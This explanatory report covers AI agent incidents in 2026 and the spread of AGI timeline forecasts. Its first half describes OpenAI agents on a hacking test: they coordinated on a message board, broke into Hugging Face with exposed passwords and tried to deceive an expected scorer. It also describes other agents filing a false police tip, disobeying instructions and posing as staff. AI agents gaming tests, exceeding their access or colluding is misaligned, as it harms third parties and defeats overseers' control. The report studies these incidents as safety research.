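The agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test with 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent software with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The instructions made clear that no other method would count. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the most the models could do, and had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation.

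Many of the tasks turned out to be impossible. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that no model has ever solved 198 of them (22%). These made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other.

On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help in an internal system that other agents could see, and some replied. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board by 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

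Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. Submitting it would have been enough to pass, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would examine the record of their actions to see how they had got the flag. OpenAI ran no such check, but the agents spent the following days looking for ways to deceive the scorer they expected.

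Agents targeted Hugging Face as a possible source of information about the scorer. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face passwords exposed on the internet. A day later hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in, including over 90% of the 533 that had already been active on the board for several hours. They broke into parts of the company's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

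OpenAI says the group "successfully completed its objectives". The break-in succeeded, but its purpose was to find a general way past the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the agents had done so by 13 July.

### How the agents organised themselves

The agent that started the message board had a limited budget. When a second agent arrived with the same task and far more budget left, the first sent it a file of notes and handed over the work. The second agent issued hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Nine of the 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that could be traced back to it. The plan outlasted the agent that began it, which is one sign of long planning, although it lasted days, not months.

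The agents also invented rules as they went along. They agreed on ways to pause or veto a risky step, and later began signing messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally posed as another. The rules didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to its proposal, then went ahead when nobody did.

Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others. Many of these agents thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they may not have been accepting a loss now for a later gain. One wrote in its reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." OpenAI had also trained its models to cooperate with other agents when given a tool for it, and thinks this training carried over to the improvised board.

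### What moved them

The first public accounts were milder. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers to the test, and quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Carreira was judging from what had happened on Hugging Face's side, whereas Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' reasoning. In it, agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

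To study motives, the investigators had an AI label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
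| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

The main motive was to get information about the scorer in about 60% of cases and to find solutions in about 30%. OpenAI's report emphasizes the search for solutions more. The explanation from Wijk and colleagues fits the events better, because agents that could already produce the flag had little use for a stolen answer. However, Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the labels carefully, and agents looking for old records may have wanted them for either purpose.

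Agents raised ethical objections in their reasoning, but these rarely had much effect. Agents vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, which they regarded as social engineering, and one agent refused to join the attack. In roughly 1,300 transcripts, between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

Part of the behaviour came from training. OpenAI found cases in which a model had earned reward by exploiting a weakness in a training task, for example by copying a program it was supposed to recreate on its own. Such probing of the model's surroundings became more frequent during one of the training runs behind the research model. The model was therefore repeating, on a far larger scale, behaviour that had earned reward in training.

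A serious weakness of the investigation is that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, read most of the transcripts. They were too long for Wijk and colleagues to read themselves during their six days at OpenAI. The investigators noticed no lies from the model but are not confident that they would have caught them. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse.

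### Other unrequested actions in 2026

Anthropic was affected as well as OpenAI. At the end of July, it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. A second disclosure followed on 9 October. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents had sent a false murder tip to the police in Philadelphia, submitted a federal form against instructions, and used a flaw in a state website to get data without paying. In the last case, the agents got something of value by improper means. The false tip is alarming, but it would have gained the agents nothing, so it is better evidence of unreliability than of strategy.

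A case involving Google's Gemini 4 Argon shows how much depends on the instructions. In October the research company Trajectory Labs asked agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that don't exist, supposedly from a benchmark owned by Epoch AI, and told them again and again never to give up. As AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* recounts, about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's real website for administrators' passwords and evaluation records. Some posed as members of staff. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognised the substitution and returned to the original. Nobody had told them to attack anything, but people had supplied both the goal and the refusal to stop. (Epoch AI could not confirm which model was involved.)

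Counting incidents won't show whether strategic behaviour is becoming more common. The security company Manifold Security has listed 59 public cases between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents did harm their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that companies fully disclosed the root cause in only 24% of them, about 14 cases, and the exact model in 12%. In most of the listed cases, outsiders therefore can't tell whether the agent was following a badly worded instruction or a plan of its own.

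### A test score or a larger plan

The simpler reading of the July incident is that the agents were trying to get a high score. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation where Greenblatt works, calls a model with this motive a reward-seeker. Its *Fitness-Seekers* describes such a model as wanting high reward in the current episode, meaning one run of one task. Impossible tasks triggered the agents' behaviour, and most of their work targeted the scorer. Wijk and colleagues call the attempts to evade security checks "fairly myopic", because the agents mostly dealt with whatever blocked their next move. The agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people.

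On the other reading, the incident was an early form of instrumental planning, in which a system gathers resources because they are useful for many purposes. Before the incident, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argued that models trained with current methods could learn goals that extend beyond their training and pursue them by seeking power. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* suggests that training on task success teaches a model goals at several levels: to succeed at the task in front of it, to repeat the kinds of action that worked before, and to gain capabilities that make it more successful in general.

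The third level would explain why 66 of the 100 agents were interested in infrastructure or passwords, and why some worked on abilities for the whole group with no clear use for their own task. It would also be the level most relevant to self-improvement. But a shared tool or password could plausibly help an agent pass its test, so the agents may have had no goal beyond that.

Both readings can be partly right. The agents planned instrumentally by dividing up work and acquiring access they expected to need later. As far as anyone has shown, they did it for a score. The July records contain no evidence that agents sought power for a purpose that would have outlasted the test.

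Good behaviour in training would not show that an AI lacks long-term aims. Redwood Research points out that a competent AI with such an aim would have a reason to get itself deployed, since deployment brings influence. Training could therefore favour this AI just as it favours one that pursues only reward. The two would act alike until a high score and long-term influence required different actions.

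### Observations that would separate the readings

Researchers could create such situations deliberately.

| Situation | If the agent wants a score | If it has a longer-term aim |
|---|---|---|
| It knows that it has already passed. | It stops. | It continues to gather access. |
| Its task is about to end. | It has no reason to prepare for unrelated tasks. | It leaves hidden access or instructions for later use. |
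| It must choose between a high score and lasting influence. | It takes the score. | It takes the influence. |
| It earns a reward for reporting another agent's misconduct. | It reports it. | It may cover for an agent that shares its aim. |

The Hugging Face incident never provided the first situation, because the agents didn't know that they could pass. It is less clear whether it provided the second. Later agents rediscovered the message board after 13 July and adopted its signing system, but this was outside the period that Wijk and colleagues studied, and they didn't investigate what the later agents used it for.

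According to The Decoder, METR called after the incident for independent investigations into whether copies of a model colluded, whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether specific training runs had reinforced the behaviour. The answers would help show whether a model was applying a trained habit or pursuing a wider aim. A model with a trained habit should misbehave mainly in situations like those in training, while one with a wider aim should also misbehave in unfamiliar ones. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

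Good behaviour in laboratory tests is becoming weaker evidence of how a model would behave elsewhere. In November 2026 METR summarised a study of 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, which found that recent models increasingly recognise which kind they are taking. They often notice that the surroundings look fake or that a task is a trap. A model with a long-term aim would have good reason to behave well in a test it recognised.

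None of the incidents described here shows an AI pursuing its own improvement as a long-term aim. The agents at OpenAI came closest when they ran experiments, shared what they learned and built better tools for the group. But they were improving their methods for passing a test, and Wijk and colleagues report no attempt by the agents to change the model they ran on or to influence its successor.

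Forecasters therefore have no series of strategic acts to extrapolate from, whereas they do have one for time horizons. How often agents act without being asked also depends on how companies set them up. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when the same test used the instructions and software of its public products. Changing the setup could make incidents rarer for a while, even as models became more capable of planning them.

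## Dates given by surveys, forecasting panels and individual forecasters

There is no record of strategic acts to extrapolate from, so people who want a date often turn to experts. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of forecasters, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable. Large surveys and panels mostly put human-level AI in the 2040s, while the AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Much of this gap arises because the forecasts are about different events, none of which is strategic self-improvement.

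### Surveys and panels

AI Impacts runs the largest surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the autumn 2023 survey, which 2,778 people with publications in leading AI venues answered. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, assuming that science continues without disruption. In the next survey, from December 2024, the date was 2042. AI Impacts also asks how likely an intelligence explosion is, but not when it would happen.

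The Forecasting Research Institute puts similar questions to a standing panel. Its experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff of frontier AI companies, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute also asks superforecasters, who earned that title by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament or by doing very well on the public website Good Judgment Open.

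In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. The panel gave these dates, its latest, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. According to Lee's (2026) summary of the definition in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, AGI must outdo the top tenth of professionals on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

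Both dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. If half of that 80% falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, so it reaches 50% somewhat later. This estimate is approximate because it combines two medians.

The dates on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, are much earlier. On 26 July 2026, it listed August 2028 for "weakly general AI", with about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", with about 1,900.

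### How the wording moves the answer

In 2023 AI Impacts asked some of its respondents about the full automation of labour instead, meaning the point at which, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts reports a combined forecast of 2116, 69 years after the date for HLMI. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Respondents may picture separate tasks when asked about HLMI and whole careers when asked about full automation, but that doesn't justify forecasting full automation so much later.

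The survey a year earlier had put full automation at 2164. The forecast moved by 48 years in one year, so even a median of 774 answers does not represent a settled belief. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents for the years in which the chance would reach fixed levels, and the other half for the chance by fixed years.

The researchers surveyed in 2023 also gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could download a large language model and fine-tune it (train it further) without help. This is a small part of AI development, and the agents of Chen and colleagues already did similar work in 2026. A writer reporting "what AI researchers expect" could therefore cite 2028, 2047 or 2116 from the same survey, depending on which question they choose.

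The Forecasting Research Institute describes possible states of AI in 2030 and asks its panel what share of panellists will later say that each fits best. The average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the "rapid" scenario. According to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this as a 23% probability and corrected it after criticism. The two differ because a forecaster could be certain that 23% of the panel will choose that scenario and that the majority will reject it.

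Forecast dates also depend on whether the question is what AI can do or what it is used for. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In June 2026 he gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He gave a 50% chance that AI would actually be doing half of all knowledge work less than ten years after AGI. The delay between capability and use may be shorter for self-improvement, since an AI company can use a new model internally before selling it.

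### The AI Futures Project's three anchors

The AI Futures Project forecasts milestones in AI research directly and publishes its method. Its dates moved later and then earlier. Its December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, and The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quoted Kokotajlo's estimate as "around 2030". The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

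Until August, the group relied on METR's time horizons to estimate when an automated coder would arrive. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. In August they therefore began using coding uplift and revenue as well.

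A coding uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't make a company's software engineers any faster, so the method tracks the part above 1 and assumes that it doubles at a steady rate. The time left until the automated coder is

T = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

where u is today's uplift, U is the uplift an automated coder would provide, and d is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's median values are 2 for u, 20 for U and five months for d. That makes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and leads from August 2026 to May 2028.

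The result depends little on U, which is the hardest number to guess. Raising it from 20 to 32, the value in the full model, delays the date by only about four months. Today's uplift matters much more. Kokotajlo regards 1.04, a figure based on METR's second trial with developers, as something like a lower bound. Starting from that value would put the automated coder in spring 2030. Starting from 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey of April 2026, would put it in September 2027.

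The doubling time is also based largely on reports from Anthropic's staff. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to about three and a half months because Claude Mythos Preview was unusually strong for its date. The two surveys are hard to compare because the earlier value is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code and the later one is a geometric mean. A constant exaggeration by staff would distort the doubling time less than a growing one, but nobody has measured which applies.

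The revenue anchor uses the leading AI developer's annual revenue, which outsiders can observe. This revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's capabilities index. Forecasters extend the trend to the revenue they would expect of a company that has just built an automated coder. That target is a guess, and revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company reserves for its customers.

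All three anchors gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo takes as a reason for somewhat more confidence. The agreement is fairly weak evidence, because the same three people chose the numbers for every anchor and concede that they may have leaned unconsciously toward their existing views. Each anchor also sets only the capability level an automated coder requires. All three dates then depend on the same forecast of how fast capability rises, so an error in that forecast would shift them all in the same direction.

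The authors then adjusted the model's output by judgement. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Halstead lowered the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. The final medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. The forecasters differ far more about how late the date could be. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of a date after April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance of a date after October 2070.

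Since August the forecasts have also been explicitly conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, the group's documentation implied that the dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some authors had assumed the opposite. Some of the change between April and August could therefore come from the condition and not from new evidence.

### The revision of November 2026

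Three months later, METR's study of Anthropic changed the group's forecasts again. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write that all six of them now think one will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially slows development. They define a superhuman AI researcher as AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

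METR's figures imply that AI makes Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the three in August, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. The authors therefore tried several other ways to estimate a date.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
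| The uplift that staff report keeps growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation keeps shifting | late 2027 |
| Each point on the capabilities index adds more uplift than the one before | July or December 2027 |
| A simplified model by Tom Davidson, which assumes that software progress alone can sustain an explosion | 2027 |
| The group's own model, keeping only runs in which AI's multiplier is 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

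These results agree more closely than their inputs justify. Most of the methods use METR's estimate, Anthropic's surveys or Anthropic's automation data, so they are mainly different ways of extrapolating from one company's most recent year. The low end of METR's range for Anthropic's pace is 1.3 times the old pace. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, its multiplier is only about 1.2. One version of the last method uses an assumed multiplier of 1.2 for May 2026, so at the low end of METR's range the multiplier would not have risen since then, and there would be little acceleration to extrapolate.

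A further weakness of the last method is that it keeps only simulated futures that the model had treated as very unlikely. This is sensible if the model is sound and the world took an unlikely path, but a surprise this large can also mean that the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in the model but could not reach strong conclusions. They published their work quickly because of the urgency and warn that it may contain errors, though they don't expect these to overturn their main findings.

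OpenAI published research in November that used a measure similar to METR's main one and found only a small increase in the rate of progress, Mother Jones reports. This is a reason to doubt that a doubled pace is normal for the field, though a forecast of when the first company will automate its research can still be based on Anthropic alone.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the revision but not its size. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks many people should have revised their dates months earlier, because the companies had been describing their own acceleration all along.

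### Other forecasters and the companies

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board who was speaking for himself, saw "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. In an interview that Mowshowitz summarises, he gave six to 12 months for a possible takeover by AI. This would require very fast progress first, but he was describing a danger he considers plausible, not a date he considers likely. The same month, METR's Ajeya Cotra said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. The word "naively" marks the figure as the result of a simple extrapolation, and quoting it as her own forecast omits her main qualification. Neither of these alarming statements is a forecast of automated research. According to Mother Jones, most people who worry about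 such risks expect them in a few years, not a few months.

Jack Clark put the chance of automated research at 60% by the end of 2028. He also gave it about a 30% chance by 2027, The Decoder reported in May 2026. That leaves around 40% for a later date or never.

OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, but a company can set a target it expects to miss, and OpenAI has given no probability of meeting this one. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a September 2026 paper with Clark, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, they wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Extending METR's trend from 16 hours, with a doubling every four months, gives a similar date of March 2028 for half a year of work. The two estimates are probably not independent, and neither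 covers whether AI could choose which projects to pursue.

Company leaders have also given dates for much broader milestones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the World Economic Forum in 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasted this with the slower progress that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected. The last prediction in the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* of October 2026 was "AGI 2027". Lee objects that the prediction doesn't define AGI, so nobody will be able to tell a year later whether it came true.

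### Reasons to expect later dates

In September 2026, Yann LeCun called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in the French magazine Alliancy. He has long argued that a system trained mainly on text doesn't learn how the physical world works. This is a strong objection to early dates for AI that can do everything people do, but a weaker one to early dates for automated AI research, which consists mostly of code, data and experiments that run on computers. If language models could take over that work, they might find the different approach that LeCun considers necessary.

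Andrej Karpathy, who released the autoresearch program, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that AGI is about a decade away. In his view agents still lack important abilities, such as learning continually from their own experience. Developers work around this by letting agents keep notes, as autoresearch itself does by recording which changes helped. Alexander lists the possibility that such notes won't be enough among his reasons for expecting later dates. Research that builds on itself for years would be the hardest test of them. (Patel himself now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz.)

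The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written a series of essays on AI and computing power, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Recent gains came with enormous increases in spending and computing power, which Mother Jones notes may not continue. The best available counterevidence is METR's finding of no significant bottleneck at Anthropic for the coming 12 months. But that finding covers only one company, extends only to late 2027, and relies on details that Anthropic redacted. Ord and METR could both be right if the slowdown begins in 2028.

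Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longtime critic of claims about AI, compared *AI 2027* to a Netflix thriller and called its story "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", The Independent reports. Vivid details make an outcome feel more probable than it is, even though each one is another thing that must come true. The objection doesn't apply to the 2026 updates, which give parameters and probabilities that critics can dispute one by one, as Ramez Naam does by comparing the forecasts with data on real work at AI companies.

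### The dates next to 2031 to 2041

The table compares these dates with the range of 5 to 15 years from 2026. It leaves out LeCun, Marcus and Ord because they object to early dates but don't give dates of their own.

| Source | Milestone | Date | Compared with 2031–2041 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 50% by 2116 | Later |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | HLMI | 50% by 2047 | Later |
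| AI Impacts, December 2024 | HLMI | 50% by 2042 | Just after |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026, experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Median 2050 | Later |
| The same panel's superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Median 2047 | Later |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | Earlier |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | Inside |
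| Karpathy | AGI | About a decade away | Inside |
| Alexander, June 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 50% by 2034 | Inside |
| Amodei, 2025 | AI better than almost all people at almost everything | 2026 or 2027 | Earlier |
| Benaich, October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 | Earlier |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated coder | Median November 2027 | Earlier |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder | Median January 2029 | Earlier |
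| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated coder | Median January 2030 | Earlier |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Earlier |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027 | Probably earlier |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI that builds its successor alone | 60% by the end of 2028 | Earlier |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) | Earlier |
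| Pachocki, Clark, Hinton, Bengio and others, September 2026 | Automation of research projects lasting months | Mid-2028 (tentative) | Earlier |
| Cotra, November 2026 | Extreme superintelligence | Within a year, "naively" | Earlier |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Possible AI takeover | 6 to 12 months | Earlier |

Only three of the 21 dates fall within the range of 5 to 15 years, and all three are for some version of general AI. Every date for automating AI research is earlier, and the dates from the surveys and the expert panel are later. The range isn't a meaningful compromise between these two groups, because the earlier dates are for automated research and the later ones are for the automation of everything.

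Most of the table also gives midpoints, which don't show how much probability forecasters put on other years. Halstead's median is earlier than the range, but he puts 20% on the period from January 2030 to January 2035 alone. Alexander's median is within the range, but the middle half of his probability spans 2027 to 2045, which is almost twice as wide.

### Why the dates differ

Different milestones explain much of the spread, but people also disagree about when the same milestone will arrive, even though they may expect similar progress in the short run. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later predicted the year's benchmark results about equally well. They disagree about what high scores imply. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who argues for dates several decades away, can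 expect much the same progress on benchmarks but disagree about how soon it would change anything outside them. New benchmark results will therefore do little to bring their forecasts closer.

Internal data can change forecasters' minds faster. In August, Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland gave medians for the automated coder that were up to 26 months apart. After METR's report, all three expected the more demanding superhuman AI researcher in 2027. But they discuss their forecasts with each other, and like everyone else outside METR and Anthropic, they could not see the redacted evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel last gave dates for AGI half a year before the report. Its next answers will show whether people outside this group find the report equally convincing.

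Selection affects every group. People who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to join an AI company or a forecasting project about it, and people who think the subject is fantasy are less likely to answer a survey about it. AI researchers usually have no practice in forecasting, and most superforecasters lack technical knowledge of AI. The panel is useful because it includes both groups, and their median dates for AGI are only three years apart.

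The effect of incentives is harder to judge. A company raising money benefits when investors believe its product will soon do most work, and a critic known for doubting such claims has a reputation to defend, but knowing these incentives doesn't reveal how large either one's error is. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic about the previous 18 months, so discounting their dates entirely would have been a mistake.

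There are also fewer independent judgements behind the early dates than there are forecasters giving them. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months instead of a shorter one partly out of deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt co-wrote the investigation of the Hugging Face attack with Cotra, and Cotra is married to Christiano. According to Mother Jones, METR disclosed in May that members of its team are socially close to people who work at the AI companies. When people who read the same report and talk to each other all move their dates in the same fortnight, their agreement adds little to the evidence in the report itself, though none of this makes their reasoning wrong.

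## How earlier forecasts turned out, and how wide the uncertainty is

People have published dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. Early forecasts were often decades too early. Recent ones have been both too early and too late, and the AI Futures Project made both errors within two years. This record helps in judging how much confidence a range like 5 to 15 years deserves, though it can't show whether that range is right.

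### Always about 20 years away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. They reduced each one to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor had given a range. These years often differed by 50 years. The most common forecast, made in 34 of the 95 predictions, was that human-level AI would arrive 16 to 25 years after the prediction date. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

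The data don't support the popular explanation that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala estimated the predictor's life expectancy in 55 cases, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. Another explanation is that a date 15 to 25 years away is close enough to make the predictor's work seem relevant, but too distant for a wrong forecast to embarrass them during their current career.

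Another of the study's findings, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, became well known but was mistaken. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the data never recorded who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column describing how each person arrived at the prediction. As a result, Good, Ray Kurzweil and three others appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups.

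Armstrong then broke the predictions down by type of predictor. Researchers working on general AI placed AI 10 to 25 years ahead in 54% of their predictions, futurists in 47%, other AI researchers in 27%, and everyone else in 13%. The tendency is therefore real in most groups, although he called the data "incredibly sparse". It is weaker among the other AI researchers, who put AI more than 75 years away almost as often as 10 to 25 years away.

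If the predicted date moves back a year every year, the forecast contains no information about the actual date. Someone who has said "in 20 years" every year since 1960 will be right exactly once, and the latest forecast could be the right one. The 15 failures are also a biased sample, since only predictions of fairly early dates could have failed by 2012.

The midpoint of "5 to 15 years" is ten years away, closer than most of the old predictions. That could mean forecasters have responded to real progress, but it is hard to tell because the range has no base year.

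### Surveys and benchmark forecasts

In the AI Impacts surveys, the combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024, a move of 18 years earlier in about two and a half years. Respondents changed from one survey to the next, but a shift this large suggests that they had underestimated how fast AI would improve. Forecasters who already expect their next revision to bring the date closer should make that revision now.

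In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts were closer, but both groups' forecasts were years too late.

Other forecasts were too optimistic. Respondents to a survey about 2025 expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. On Metaculus, the forecast date for "weakly general AI" has moved later, to August 2028 as of July 2026. Such a date can move later either because progress was disappointing or because nobody has run the tests that the question requires.

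Predicting benchmark scores well is limited evidence that someone can predict when a first-ever event will happen. According to research Armstrong and Sotala summarise, experts judge best when they make the same kind of judgement repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. Benchmark forecasters get this feedback every few months, but nobody has had it on a forecast of autonomous self-improvement, because that hasn't happened yet. Epoch AI found that, for 2025, people who expected HLMI early predicted benchmark scores about as well as people who expected it late.

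How reliable a forecast is also depends on whether the remaining work is of a familiar kind. Armstrong and Sotala note that people can estimate fairly well when a video game will be finished, even though making one is creative, but not when the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, will be proved, because the proof needs an idea that nobody has had. If Anthropic is right that AI progress mostly consists of scaling things up and fixing what breaks, automated research is more like making the video game. If an AI needs a new idea to learn how to choose research goals, strategic self-improvement is more like finding the proof, and trends in past work can't be used to predict when that idea will arrive.

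Forecasters can avoid some of this by also predicting intermediate steps. Anthropic has forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction but says it should have been more precise and included intermediate predictions. The essay therefore defines the claim in a way that can be checked and describes the progress that would have to come first. It judges the forecast unlikely to come true.

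### Grading *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025 made many checkable predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its first year with what had happened. They gave each measured quantity a pace, which is 100% if reality kept up with the scenario and 50% if it moved half as fast. The overall pace was about 65%. In July they raised this to "more like 75%" after a preliminary look at newer data. Most of the scenario's descriptive predictions were on schedule, including the prediction that agents for everyday errands would appear but struggle to find users.

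The grade depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 65% by first averaging within categories, so that a category with many predictions didn't dominate. A plain average of all the individual predictions is 75%, and their median is 84%.

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: best SWE-bench Verified score by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too optimistic |
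| *AI 2027*: an AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | OpenAI, by October 2025 | Too optimistic |
| *AI 2027*: OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly too cautious |
| Survey about 2025: combined revenue of the leading AI companies | About half the actual figure | About twice the forecast | Too cautious |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022: gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2030 (experts), 2035 (superforecasters) | July 2025 | Too cautious |

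The grade for time horizons depends heavily on which version of the forecast is used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as the forecasting model implied, but only 0.66 times as fast as the group's published curve, which contained an error. The scenario looks much further off in Naam's comparison with real research tasks at OpenAI.

*AI 2027* places the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence in 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, that period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, counting from the scenario's publication, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. After a year of data, the range of dates was therefore fairly narrow, but only if all progress continued at the same fraction of the scenario's pace.

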